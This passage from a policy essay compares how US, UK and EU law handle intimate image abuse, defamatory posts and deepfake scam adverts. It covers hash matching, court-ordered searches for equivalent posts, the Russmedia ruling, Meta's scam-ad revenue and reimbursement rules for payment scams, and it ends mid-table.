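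So there is a good case for removing first, but it is much harder to defend the lack of any appeal. An uploader who receives a copyright notice can send a counter-notice, while the Take It Down Act gives the performer whose video was removed no equivalent. Defenders of the Act reasonably answer that the copyright procedure would be cruel here, because a man who had posted his former girlfriend's pictures could get them restored by filling in a form, and she would have to sue him to keep them offline. The platform could instead keep the picture down while a moderator considers the objection, and ask for proof of identity only when there is a dispute. Platforms are free to offer this now, and Orrick advises them to tell both the poster and the requester what they have decided. Congress should have required such an appeal, since it would burden victims very little.

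The Act is harder to defend on encryption. The FTC lists messaging services among the platforms covered and mentions messages as a place where intimate images may appear. A recipient can show an end-to-end encrypted service one message, but the service can't read other people's messages to look for copies. Critics fear that a company facing $53,088 per violation would weaken its encryption rather than argue about what it could have done. A court would probably find that reasonable efforts don't include searching messages a service can't read, but the FTC could remove the doubt by saying so in its guidance.

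### A hash from the victim's own phone

Before anyone has posted an image, a victim can add its hash to the list that the British system relies on. Suppose a woman's former husband threatens to publish a video of her. She goes to StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL operates, and selects the video on her phone. The phone computes the hash and sends only that to StopNCII and the companies that use its list, so she doesn't have to share the video. NCMEC has a similar service for images of people under 18, called Take It Down, which is older than the Act and separate from it.

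This arrangement requires the victim to have the file. That may be no trouble if she or her husband recorded the video, but if she has only seen a deepfake on a website, she has to save a copy before she can hash it. An American removal request needs only enough information to find the picture, such as a link.

The privacy of the method also creates a weakness, because StopNCII never sees the image or video behind a hash, whereas the IWF checks each image before listing it. Someone could submit a hash of a film poster, a news photograph of a politician or a performer's lawful video, and whoever receives the list has to allow for that.

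### What Ofcom asks services to do

In Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on May 18, the regulator decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images ahead of other safety measures on which it had consulted at the same time. The recommendation carries the label ICU C14, and its full text is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). It concerns services on which users can share photographs or videos, if they fall into one of these groups:

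- pornography services at high risk of intimate image abuse, whatever their size
- file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk, whatever their size
- other services at high risk with more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain
- large services at medium or high risk

A service in scope should check every image and video that its users share publicly. It should check existing content within a reasonable time, and new uploads before other people can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. The measure does not cover private messages. The service should use perceptual hashes, although cryptographic hashes are enough for video if the hash list does not support perceptual ones.

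Ofcom doesn't require any particular list, but the list should contain hashes of a significant number of original items, stay up to date and be secure against tampering. Ofcom says it wants services to use one at least as good as StopNCII's. If a service learns of an intimate image that is missing from its list, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. That way, a report to one company can protect the victim on other companies' services.

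Ofcom requires a service to treat the first upload that matches an unverified hash as suspicious and to review the upload before deciding whether to remove it. If the picture is a film poster, it stays up. If it is an intimate image and the service judges it illegal, the service may remove later matches automatically, as long as it has enough confidence in its tool. If the service changes the settings of its perceptual matching, the next match with each unverified hash counts as a first match again.

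This takes little work, because a service that finds a hundred copies has to review only one. It protects against absurd entries on the hash list better than against malicious ones. A moderator can easily see that a film poster is not an intimate image, but nothing in a performer's lawful video shows that she agreed to its publication. The video's hash is on the list, which suggests that she did not, but the moderator is supposed to be checking whether the listing is right. A performer whose enemy has hashed her videos would have to appeal, and the British rules, unlike the American Act, give users a right to complain about wrongful removal.

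A service that determines that a hash on the list does not come from an intimate image should take reasonable steps to have it removed. Ofcom adds a condition for perceptual matching, because a harmless beach photograph may match a correct hash merely by resembling the victim's picture. Deleting the hash would then remove the victim's protection. An innocent match therefore counts against the hash only if the service reasonably believes that the two hashes are exactly the same.

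Ofcom sets no minimum for precision or recall. Each service must strike an appropriate balance between the two, taking into account how common intimate image abuse is on the service, what share of its matches are false, and how well it catches the false ones. It must record its reasoning in writing. As with abuse images, it must also review the balance at least every six months and have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches.

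The right balance will differ between services, because matches are more reliable where listed images are more common. The earlier table showed 67% precision when one upload in a million was a listed image. At the same setting, a pornography site where one upload in 10,000 is a listed image would have 99.5% precision. But false matches are easier to overlook on that site, because they too will mostly show naked adults. On a family photo service, a larger share of matches will be false, but the false ones will be easier to recognise.

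Ofcom's flexibility is reasonable when services vary this much, but it makes the measure hard to judge from outside. Victims can't tell whether the search works if only the company and the regulator see the written record. Britain could follow the EU's temporary rules on scanning messages for child abuse, which require companies to publish their false positive rates.

### The first British investigations and the 48-hour duty

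The matching measure took effect on September 30, 2026. It is a recommendation in a code of practice, so a service may use other methods, but Ofcom said in September that the service must then prove they are equally effective. Fines for breaking the underlying legal duties can reach 10% of a company's global annual revenue.

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on October 26, reports that Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and that several were adopting StopNCII's list. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it chose not to name because of the nature of the sites, but had not announced any findings.

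Several other services had responded by blocking visitors from Britain, which let them avoid spending anything on searching. Blocking makes a picture harder for the victim's neighbours and colleagues to find, which may be what she cares about most, but the picture remains available to the rest of the world and to anyone in Britain who can disguise their location.

Ofcom's programme concentrates on adult sites and instant messaging, where it sees particularly high risk. Matching is poorly suited to messaging because it can cover only material shared publicly, and much of what people send through these services is private. It cannot cover, for example, a private group where a woman's former classmates share pictures of her.

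A separate law, the Crime and Policing Act, enacted on April 29, 2026, requires platforms to have systems for removing reported intimate images within 48 hours. Under the process the UK government described in March, the person reporting an image must declare that it is intimate and that they are the person shown or are acting on that person's behalf. They must also identify the image and give contact details. The platform can refuse if it considers either declaration wrong. Ministers can add further requirements, including evidence, if people misuse the procedure.

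The duty also covers search engines, which must ensure that people can no longer reach the picture through their results. This could help most with sites that ignore both victims and regulators. The American Act applies to services that mainly carry users' posts or regularly publish such images, and a search engine does not obviously fit either description.

The two laws also differ in what counts as a breach. The April wording in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires a service to operate "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported content, so a British service with a good system does not necessarily breach the duty by missing one picture. The American penalty applies to each violation, which gives a platform more reason to worry about an individual request. But in Britain it will be a crime to disobey a formal Ofcom decision requiring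 the removal of intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

The 48-hour duty is less settled in practice than the matching measure. In September, Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the duty, but gave no date for enforcing the duty. Until the codes change, platforms have no guidance from Ofcom on how to comply with the statute.

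### What the victim still has to do

The table compares the American removal procedure with the British matching measure, leaving aside the 48-hour duty.

| | US Take It Down Act | UK measure ICU C14 |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Finds the picture on each service and sends a request to each | Hashes the file once, and reports it to services that do not use the list |
| Copies that escape | Later uploads, newly generated pictures, copies on services she has not searched, and perhaps all edited copies | Heavily edited copies, newly generated pictures, private messages, and copies on services outside the measure |
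| Who pays for searching | The victim for the first copy on each service, the platform for its duplicates | The services for checking uploads, and whoever funds the list |

The difference grows with time. Suppose that 12 of the 20 services holding the woman's video use the shared list, and that every month somebody posts it again on five of them. Under the American rule, she sends 20 requests at the start, then has to find and report 60 new copies over the next year. In Britain, she hashes the video once and reports it to the eight services that don't use the list. If the new copies are spread evenly across the 20 services, 24 of them appear on those eight, and she has to report these too. If all 20 services used the list, she would need to report only copies that had changed too much to match.

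The American law could come close to this without an amendment. If the platforms that remove a picture also shared its hash, as the FTC suggests, one request would protect a woman on all of them. They already have the file, so they would need nothing else from her. But the benefit of sharing goes to her and to other companies, not to the platform that shares, so a suggestion is a weak way to get platforms to do it.

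In Britain, the services bear most of the cost of matching. Those that already match abuse images can reuse much of the software and many of the moderators, so they should spend much less than if they were starting from nothing. Small file-sharing and pornography sites may find matching burdensome, but the case against exempting them is the same as for abuse images.

A charity, SWGfL, maintains the list for now. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* mentions a duty on ministers to designate a registry, and names the Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, as a possible choice. Osborne Clarke reports that platforms may have to pay fees towards an official register and remove and block whatever it lists. The government has said it wants victims to have to report an image only once. A compulsory register would come much closer to that than a 48-hour deadline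 on each platform, and the fees would make the companies that carry the images pay for the search. But a false entry would do more damage, because every platform would block the same lawful video, so the register would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

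## EU courts: equivalent posts and checks before publication

In its matching code, Ofcom tells certain services to check every picture their users post publicly. In the European Union, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online platforms, forbids states from imposing general monitoring on hosts. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) show how much searching a host may still have to do. In 2019, the CJEU allowed a national court to make Facebook look for other versions of one unlawful statement. In December 2025, it required a marketplace to check certain adverts before publishing them, even if nobody had complained.

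### What the ban covers and why it exists

Article 8 of the DSA took over a rule from Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). States may not place hosts under a general obligation to monitor what they store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Hosts may still search voluntarily, and Article 7 protects those that do so in good faith. European hosts therefore avoid the dilemma that Stratton Oakmont created for American ones.

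According to the directive's preamble, which the CJEU quotes at length in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), member states' different rules on when a host was liable hampered cross-border services. The EU wanted online commerce to develop freely, and the preamble links the free movement of these services to freedom of expression.

The ban also makes economic sense. A host that must look for everything unlawful has to identify unlawful posts as well as locate them, so it must decide whether each insult is defamatory and whether each person in a photograph consented. As the hundred-copies table showed, this can cost society far more than searching for copies of a reported file. The ban rules out a general duty to look for everything unlawful but still allows a duty to search for those copies.

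The directive's preamble allows monitoring obligations "in a specific case". The directive does not define that phrase, so the courts had to define it.

### Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook

In April 2016, a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens' support for a minimum income for refugees. The preview showed a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party's group in parliament, and the user added a comment that the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. In July, Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete the comment. Facebook did not, and in December a court in Vienna ordered the company to stop publishing her photograph alongside the same allegations or others with an equivalent meaning. Facebook then blocked the original post in Austria.

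An appeal court upheld the order for identical allegations. For equivalent ones, it limited the order to posts that somebody had brought to Facebook's attention, which would have left her to search for them. Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed a broader order.

The CJEU held that a court can order a host to remove statements identical or equivalent to one already declared illegal. The directive shields a host from liability for posts it does not know about, but a court can still order the host to end or prevent an infringement. A statement that a court has examined and declared illegal is a specific case, and other users of a social network may well repost it, so the order can cover identical statements, whoever posts them. It can also cover equivalent ones, because a defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its exact words. If the order covered only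 identical statements, an uploader could escape it by changing a few words, and the victim would have to sue again.

The CJEU allows an order to search for equivalent statements only if the message remains essentially unchanged and the order specifies what to look for, such as the victim's name and the content that counts as equivalent. The host must not have to make "an independent assessment" of a post because its wording differs. The CJEU thought these conditions kept the burden reasonable, since the host can use automated search tools.

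Suppose a court has declared the sentence "Anna Berg took a bribe for the airport contract" illegal, and its order lists her name, the bribe and the airport. The table shows how the conditions would probably apply to later posts.

| Later post | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| Another user posts the same sentence | Yes, it is identical |
| "Berg pocketed a bribe over the airport" | Yes, the message is the same and all the listed elements are there |
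| "We all know who paid for Berg's new house" | Probably not, because the host would have to work out what the post implies |
| "Berg took no bribe for the airport contract, a court finds" | No, but a crude search tool would flag it |

Under these conditions, the victim identifies the false statement, the court decides whether it is illegal and describes it, and the host locates posts that fit the description. This is close to the arrangement with the lowest total in the hundred-copies table. It also protects users better than a victim's report alone, because a judge examines the statement before any software deletes copies of it.

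Requiring a court order makes the first step much harder, though. Glawischnig-Piesczek waited five months between her letter to Facebook and the first order. An order also binds only the host it names, so the woman with a hundred copies on twenty services might need twenty orders. The procedure suits a politician with a lawyer and one persistent lie on one large network, but it is nearly useless to somebody who needs an intimate image removed everywhere within a week.

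*Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019) notes that the ruling also gives national courts the difficult job of defining equivalent content. Smaller platforms seem to have the same duty as Facebook, although a lie spreads more slowly and less widely on them. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept" that could lead to severe restrictions on speech.

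Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, raised a more serious objection. If an order is lawful only when the host does not have to assess the posts, a court apparently cannot require employees to review and correct the filter's decisions. A human reviewer would overturn the filter's decision on a post like the last one in the table. A condition meant to protect hosts from difficult legal judgements may therefore leave their users less protected.

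The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) later upheld an order of this kind against Facebook. It found that the order made clear why the comments were unlawful, and held that Facebook could comply without autonomous examination or disproportionate monitoring.

### The false advert on publi24.ro

On August 1, 2018, somebody placed an advert on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It presented a woman as offering sexual services, and included her telephone number and photographs of her used without her consent. She asked Russmedia to remove it, and the company did so in less than an hour. By then, other websites had copied the advert, and their copies stayed online.

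Notice and takedown can hardly work faster than this, and it still did not protect her. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) records that a Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, not liable for what its users published. A third court then asked the CJEU for guidance.

The CJEU decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which places most of its duties on the "controller" of personal data, whoever decides why and how the data are processed. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), Russmedia qualified even though an unknown person wrote the advert, because its terms allowed it to use, copy, change and pass on any advert for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia also decided how the site presented adverts, for how long and under which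 headings, and it let people advertise anonymously. The CJEU treated Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers.

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, which include information about a person's sex life, health, religion or political opinions. A marketplace that knows, or ought to know, that its users tend to place adverts containing such data has four duties:

- It must identify those adverts before publishing them.
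- It must check whether the advertiser is the person whose sensitive data appear in the advert.
- If the advertiser is somebody else, it must refuse the advert unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies.
- It must take security measures to prevent other websites from copying the advert and publishing it unlawfully.

A photograph does not show whether the person in it consented to the advertisement, and only that person can say. A marketplace can get round this problem by asking the advertiser for identification and comparing it with the photograph. The marketplace can often make this check itself, while there is still only one copy of the advertisement to stop.

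The cost of identity checks depends on how many adverts need them. Suppose a marketplace receives a million adverts a year, its software picks out 20,000 that may contain sensitive data, and each check costs €2. The checks would cost €40,000 a year. If the Romanian court's €7,000 is a fair measure of the harm from one such advert, stopping six a year would prevent more harm than the checks cost. This leaves out the cost of the software and, more importantly, the risk to honest advertisers. A sex worker who advertises lawfully would have to give a website her real name, and a leak could do her great harm.

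The duty to prevent copying is much less convincing. A site can block automated copying programs, but anyone who can see an advert can take a screenshot of it. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* that the CJEU did not say which measures would be enough. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, so a marketplace that makes a reasonable effort probably does not breach the duty just because somebody copies an advert.

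Under the four duties, somebody also still has to find the copies that already exist elsewhere. In March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) made the publisher of a false report responsible for part of that work, in a case between the singer Helene Fischer and the newspaper Bild. heise online's *Digital Cleaning Crew* reports that a claim for removal can extend to copies and archived versions, such as those in the Wayback Machine. This responsibility is sensible for a newspaper that wrote the false report itself, but the ruling does not automatically apply to a marketplace that published a stranger's advert.

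### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Russmedia did not know about the advert until the woman complained, and then it acted quickly. Those are the conditions of the hosting exemption in Article 14 of the old directive, now Article 6 of the DSA. But the directive does not cover data protection, so the CJEU concluded that neither the exemption nor the ban on general monitoring could reduce a controller's duties under the GDPR. Russmedia could still rely on both in other matters, such as a claim only for defamation.

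The case arose under the directive, which "shall not apply to" data protection. The DSA uses slightly different words and is "without prejudice to" data protection, but Linklaters thinks the same approach is likely. The German law firm Loschelder (2026) agrees and points to Article 2(4)(g) of the DSA, which also gives data protection law priority.

### From a marketplace to social networks

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) think its reasoning could affect any platform that carries users' posts about people and makes money from spreading them. According to an analysis on LexBlog, the ruling should be read cautiously because the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a marketplace with particular terms.

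The case for including social networks rests on the reasons Russmedia was a controller. A social network also takes broad rights over what its users post. It arguably has more influence than a marketplace over who sees a post, because its software chooses what appears in each user's feed, and it sells advertising around that feed. If setting headings and display times made Russmedia a controller, ranking billions of posts would seem to make a social network one too.

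The case against the duties is that they would burden ordinary conversation. People on social networks often mention a brother's illness or a neighbour's politics. Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day and 1% contain sensitive data about somebody else. Checking those posts at €2 each would cost €730 million a year. The loss of speech would be worse, because few people would obtain written consent before telling friends that a brother was in hospital. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* doubts that even marketplaces could manage the duties if they are small or carry very many adverts.

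Both arguments can be right, because a controller does not necessarily have to check every post. The CJEU said that a controller's measures must fit the nature of the processing and the likelihood and severity of the risk. A social network may well be a controller without having to hold back every post that mentions an illness. A pornography site that accepts anonymous uploads is much more like publi24.ro, and checking that the uploader is the person shown, or has her consent, would be proportionate there.

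### Whether the checks amount to general monitoring

The CJEU added that the marketplace's duties could not "in any event" count as general monitoring. A reasonable argument for this is that the GDPR regulates what a company does with personal data for its own purposes, and every controller has to know whether it may publish what it publishes. The duties are also limited to one category of information, whereas general monitoring would mean looking for any kind of illegality.

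The opposing argument is stronger on the facts. A marketplace cannot pick out the adverts with sensitive data unless it examines all of them. An order like the one against Facebook also requires the host's software to check every post, but for a message that a court has already described. Russmedia has no such description and must decide for itself whether an advert contains sensitive data and whether the person concerned consented. That looks very much like the independent assessment that the CJEU ruled out in 2019.

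So the priority of data protection law is a sounder basis for the ruling than the claim that no general monitoring takes place. But it could make the ban on general monitoring much less important, because nearly every harmful post about a person contains personal data. The false advert about the woman damaged both her reputation and her privacy. A claimant in her position now has good reason to sue under the GDPR, where the ban does not protect the host. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) concludes that the ruling significantly weakens hosts' protection, but that how much depends on how broadly courts read it.

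### Near-identical posts in German courts

German courts already required hosts to search for near-identical posts before the Russmedia ruling. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, went to court over deepfake adverts that used his face on Meta's services. In an urgent decision of March 4, 2025 (case 16 W 10/25), the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that a host notified of one infringing post must also block posts with equivalent content. According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the victim does not have to send another notice. SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented von Hirschhausen, says the duty covers "semantically identical" posts, even if their text or picture is not exactly the same.

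The Frankfurt decision goes further than the order against Facebook. In the Austrian case, a court had declared the statement illegal before Facebook had to search for similar posts. In Frankfurt, the victim's notice was enough to start the search, so he only has to send a message instead of filing a lawsuit. However, the host must decide whether the notice is right, and if it gets this wrong, it will repeat the mistake for every similar post. That risk is small for a deepfake of a doctor selling something, since he knows whether he made the advert. It would be larger if a politician falsely denied that a recording was genuine.

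The decision does not solve the problem of new fakes. If a scammer generates a new video of von Hirschhausen with a different script, a court is unlikely to call it semantically identical, and matching software would probably miss it anyway.

The most important German case concerns a false quotation. In 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's name wrong on television. Renate Künast, a Green politician, told him that integration begins when he, as a German, remembers that name. For years, Facebook users have shared a picture of Künast with an invented version of her remark, which says that integration begins when Germans learn Turkish. Meta removed the copies she reported but refused to prevent similar ones.

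Künast sued in April 2021. According to HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports her case, Meta's position was that victims should search for the posts and report them. Meta also said it lacked the technology to search for them itself. In 2022, the regional court in Frankfurt rejected this and held that Meta must look for posts with the same meaning and delete them. An appeal court agreed that the duty begins once Meta knows of the defamatory content, as Digital Watch's *German court orders Meta to delete defamatory content* reports.

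The case is also a real example of the objection from Stanford CIS. Some users share the picture with a caption saying that the quotation is false. According to the judgment of the regional court, the LG Frankfurt, both sides agreed that software could not reliably judge such captions and that a person would have to decide. Meta would delete the corrections too if it deleted every match, but if it left up every picture with a caption, people who believe the quotation could avoid deletion by adding a few words.

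Human review would not cost much here. Suppose that Meta's software finds 10,000 copies of the picture and that 500 have captions rejecting the quotation. A moderator who spends twenty seconds on each copy needs about 56 hours, which costs roughly €1,100 at €20 an hour, or €2.20 for each correction kept online. The moderator only has to decide whether the caption rejects the quotation, because a court has already found the quotation defamatory. The CJEU could reasonably hold that such a check is not an independent assessment, although its emphasis on automated tools in 2019 suggests otherwise.

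Künast v Meta is still undecided. In February 2025, the BGH paused the case to wait for the Russmedia ruling (Etteldorf 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*). On October 27, 2026, after a hearing, it referred several questions to the CJEU. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, reports that Künast told the judges that a private person cannot hire thirty people to look for such posts around the world. Her lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, welcomed the referral because courts in other countries would follow the CJEU's answer.

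The referral suggests that the BGH did not think Russmedia had settled what a social network must do. Künast has the better case on who can search more easily, because Meta can search all of its posts and she cannot. Meta's strongest argument is about captions, and it supports requiring human review of the matches rather than leaving the searching to her.

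## Deepfake scam adverts: victims, banks or advertising platforms

Scammers used Eckart von Hirschhausen's face in adverts to take other people's money, and harmed his reputation in the process. Somebody who believes such an advert can lose their savings. The platform earns a fee for showing it, so the company that can see the harm first may have a financial reason not to look for it.

### From the advert to the payment

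Scam adverts are cheap to run. The British consumer organisation Which? (2025) describes an investment scam on Meta's services that used deepfakes of the politician Keir Starmer. The advertisers spent a little over £21,000 on more than 250 adverts in one month, or roughly £84 each.

In a typical case, a scammer opens an advertising account, uploads the fake video and bids for space in an automatic auction. A retired teacher sees the video, clicks it and leaves his phone number. A caller posing as an investment adviser then spends several weeks persuading him to send money to the account of a "mule", someone who lets criminals use their account. Because the teacher approves each payment himself, British regulators call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

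| | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scammer | The whole scheme | From the start |
| Platform | The video, the page it links to, the advertiser's account and any complaints | Before anyone sees the advert |
| Telecoms company | Which numbers the caller rings, and how often | After the victim responds |
| Sending bank | The amount, the payee and the customer's usual habits | When the victim tries to pay |
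| Receiving bank | Payments from several strangers, and quick transfers out | As the money arrives |
| Victim | The advert and the adviser's story | Throughout, but he learns last that they are false |

Victims may learn very late that they have been scammed. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, cites evidence that people take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams. By then the money has usually gone. Across all APP scams that qualify for reimbursement, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value.

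A deepfake advert of Starmer is easier to identify as fake than an intimate image, because his office can tell anyone who asks that he isn't selling investments. But many scam adverts don't show a famous person, and the platform then has to judge whether an unfamiliar business is honest.

### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

On November 6, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of internal Meta documents in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. For "higher risk" adverts alone, which show clear signs of fraud, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion a day and earned about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

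Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, and Meta called this higher price a penalty bid. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes.

According to another document, in the first half of 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to reduce its revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by blocking honest adverts by mistake counted towards the limit. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from higher-risk adverts, so even a team that made no mistakes would have reached the limit after removing adverts worth less than 4% of that revenue. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less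 than it earned from these adverts.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give the corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta acted only when regulators forced it to. He said users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

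Those replies don't answer the main question. A fall in reports is encouraging, but people who haven't noticed a scam don't report it, and a count of removals doesn't show how many adverts remain. Reuters chose which documents to quote, so the corrected estimate would be useful to both sides.

### The ability to search and the incentive to search

A second Reuters article, from December 2025, describes something closer to an experiment. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to deal with them, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

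Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Scammers may also have learned to evade the team's methods. But Meta's tools can hardly have become so much worse in a few months, so the most likely explanation is that Meta could find many more of the adverts when it tried harder. Trying harder was expensive, because Meta's sales to Chinese advertisers were about $18 billion in 2024, so ten percentage points were worth about $1.8 billion a year.

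A platform may also set a high threshold for bans out of a legitimate concern for honest advertisers. By the same reasoning as for false removal requests, a ban does more good than harm if the probability that an advertiser is a scammer is above w / (h + w), where h is now the harm a scammer does and w is the harm of banning an honest business.

A 95% threshold minimises harm only if banning an honest advertiser (w) does 19 times as much harm as failing to ban a fraudulent one (h). That is hard to believe for most scams, because a wrongly banned shop loses sales until it wins an appeal, while one fraudulent advertiser can take the savings of several people.

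The threshold makes more sense if the platform considers only its own revenue. In an invented example, 200 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being scammers. Each scammer would take $5,000 from victims, each honest business would lose $2,000 if banned, and each advertiser pays the platform $1,000. Banning all 200 would save victims about $800,000 and cost honest businesses about $80,000. The platform would lose $200,000, so it has no financial reason to ban them unless it is liable for the victims' losses.

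Penalty bids fall between a ban and doing nothing. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue after Meta introduced them, which suggests that they priced out some scammers. But Meta keeps the extra money from scammers who still win auctions, and honest businesses under suspicion have to pay it too. Holding a suspected advertiser's adverts until it proves its identity would usually be better. An honest business would then lose a few days of advertising instead of its account, which lowers w and so justifies acting on weaker suspicion.

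### Britain makes payment firms share the bill

Britain has put the cost of authorised push payment (APP) scams on banks and other payment firms. Under a rule that took effect on October 7, 2024, the firm that sent a payment must normally reimburse the victim within five business days, and the firm that received it bears half the cost. The rule caps required reimbursement at £85,000 per claim. The sending firm can deduct an excess of up to £100, and can refuse to reimburse customers who did not take enough care. It can do neither if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

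If the teacher loses £10,000 and his bank deducts the full £100, he gets back £9,900 and each firm pays £4,950. If he loses £120,000, the rule leaves him at least £35,000 short, though some banks choose to pay more. The platform that showed him the advert pays nothing in either case.

The rule makes the receiving firm pay half of the reimbursement. Before it, receiving firms generally did not reimburse victims, so a bank that made it easy for money mules to open accounts left other banks and their customers with the losses. Among sending firms, members of a voluntary code reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while firms outside it reimbursed 17%.

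The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 31, 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in scams that qualified for reimbursement. Many losses do not qualify, including payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed domestic losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams, including many that the reimbursement rule excludes, and found that the share reimbursed had risen from 54% to 65%. The share at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that gap.

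According to Payment Expert (2026), the British banks' trade association, UK Finance, wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention and Ofcom to impose tougher duties on high-risk platforms. In November 2026, however, Ofcom decided to drop its plan for automatic fraud detection.

### The EU, Australia and the United States

The European Union's payment services reform takes a step towards making platforms pay for scam losses. Under the deal negotiators reached in November 2025, a payment firm must cover its customers' losses if it lacks appropriate fraud prevention, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Linklaters explains that a platform must repay a payment firm that has reimbursed a customer if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation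 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated April 17, contains the final compromise text. The Parliament's economic committee had approved the rules by May 5, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026).

This is notice and takedown with added liability for losses, and it leaves platforms with little reason to search. Suppose an advert takes money from one person a day for ten days. If a bank reports it on the fourth day and the platform ignores the report, the platform may have to pay for the later victims' losses, but payment firms or customers bear the earlier ones. If the scammer replaces the advert every three days, the platform may never owe anything. Victims cannot be relied on to report an investment advert quickly, because most of them still believe the investment is real.

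Another part of the deal handles this problem better. Large platforms and search engines may carry adverts for financial services only from firms authorised to provide them, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Like the Russmedia ruling, this rule requires a check before publication, but the check is much easier because the platform only has to confirm that the advertiser is on an official register, not decide whether a video of a politician is real. Scammers can still steal an authorised firm's identity or disguise the advert as a news story, so the platform would also have to verify who is opening the account.

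Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which its parliament passed in February 2025, places duties on companies in several sectors. The government can designate which sectors are covered, beginning with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Companies in a designated sector must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, or risk fines of more than A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from any company that failed in its duties but, unlike British bank customers, have no automatic right to reimbursement.

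The Australian approach fits scams best because it makes each company responsible for the part it can see. But the teacher may face a bank, a phone company and a platform that blame one another and hold most of the evidence. Britain's fixed split avoids that dispute, but it applies regardless of who was at fault.

The United States is at an earlier stage. On September 24, 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, or take other action, to address how platforms optimise adverts. It did not detail specific changes, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's notice as saying that platforms profit from optimising adverts for other companies "regardless of whether the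 third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reports the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", which economists would call an externality.

Optimisation matters because the platform does more than host the advert; its software also finds the people most likely to respond. According to Meta's documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, since the software selects adverts by interest. A rule about optimisation could, for example, bar platforms from targeting a suspect's adverts at people who have clicked on similar ones, without requiring certainty about the advertiser. But the present rule, as its name suggests, concerns governments and businesses, so an advert with a cloned actor might fall outside it.

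| | Who repays the victim | When the platform pays |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Never under this rule |
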